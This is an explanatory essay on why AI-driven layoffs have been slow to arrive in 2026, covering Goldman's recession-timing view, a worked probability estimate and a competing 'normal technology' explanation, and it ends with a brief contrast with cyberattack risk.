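Many people expected AI layoffs to start in 2026, but Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that new claims for unemployment benefit fell to their lowest four-week average on record. Goldman's economists expect one more year of little hiring and little firing before AI has a larger effect.

Part of the delay comes from the difference between tasks and jobs. McCrory found no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task. When AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10% and produce up to ten times as much. Whether they keep their jobs depends on demand. If customers want ten times as much software, a company still needs all its programmers, but if they want only twice as much, it needs a fifth of them. Amodei made the optimistic version of this argument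 in May 2026, but by June he was again warning of lasting job losses.

Also, only 25% of American workplaces use AI in any part of their business, compared with more than 60% in computing and publishing. Anthropic is far from a typical employer, since its engineers build the AI tools they use. Managers may also keep people for reasons unrelated to output. Having "people to boss around" is the first of eight such reasons listed by the political writer Richard Hanania.

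Goldman's economists think a recession would end the delay. The share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk or machine operator fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. In Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, the bank's estimate comes with the same expectation that companies will save their layoffs for a downturn. If so, a one-year forecast of mass layoffs is mostly a forecast of a recession. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a recession next year, a 30% chance of an AI layoff wave if it comes, and a 2% chance otherwise. The overall chance is

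0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 2% ≈ 6%

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different explanation, that AI is a "normal technology" that will change most jobs without eliminating them. Goldman's view that job losses are delayed can be tested in the next recession, when employment in the jobs most exposed to AI should fall further than in other jobs and stay down afterwards. If employment in those jobs recovers as usual, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will look more convincing. Without a prediction like this, saying that losses are delayed can become an excuse that no evidence would refute, like the claim that a warning prevented the harm.

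AI's slow effect on jobs is little reassurance about cyberattacks. Unemployment can reach 10% only if many thousands of employers reorganise their work, and an election result changes only if many voters change their minds, but a destructive worm needs just one group able and willing to release it. Attackers don't have to wait for a recession or persuade managers, though they face other obstacles, such as the need for practical skill, which the beginners in the biology trial lacked.
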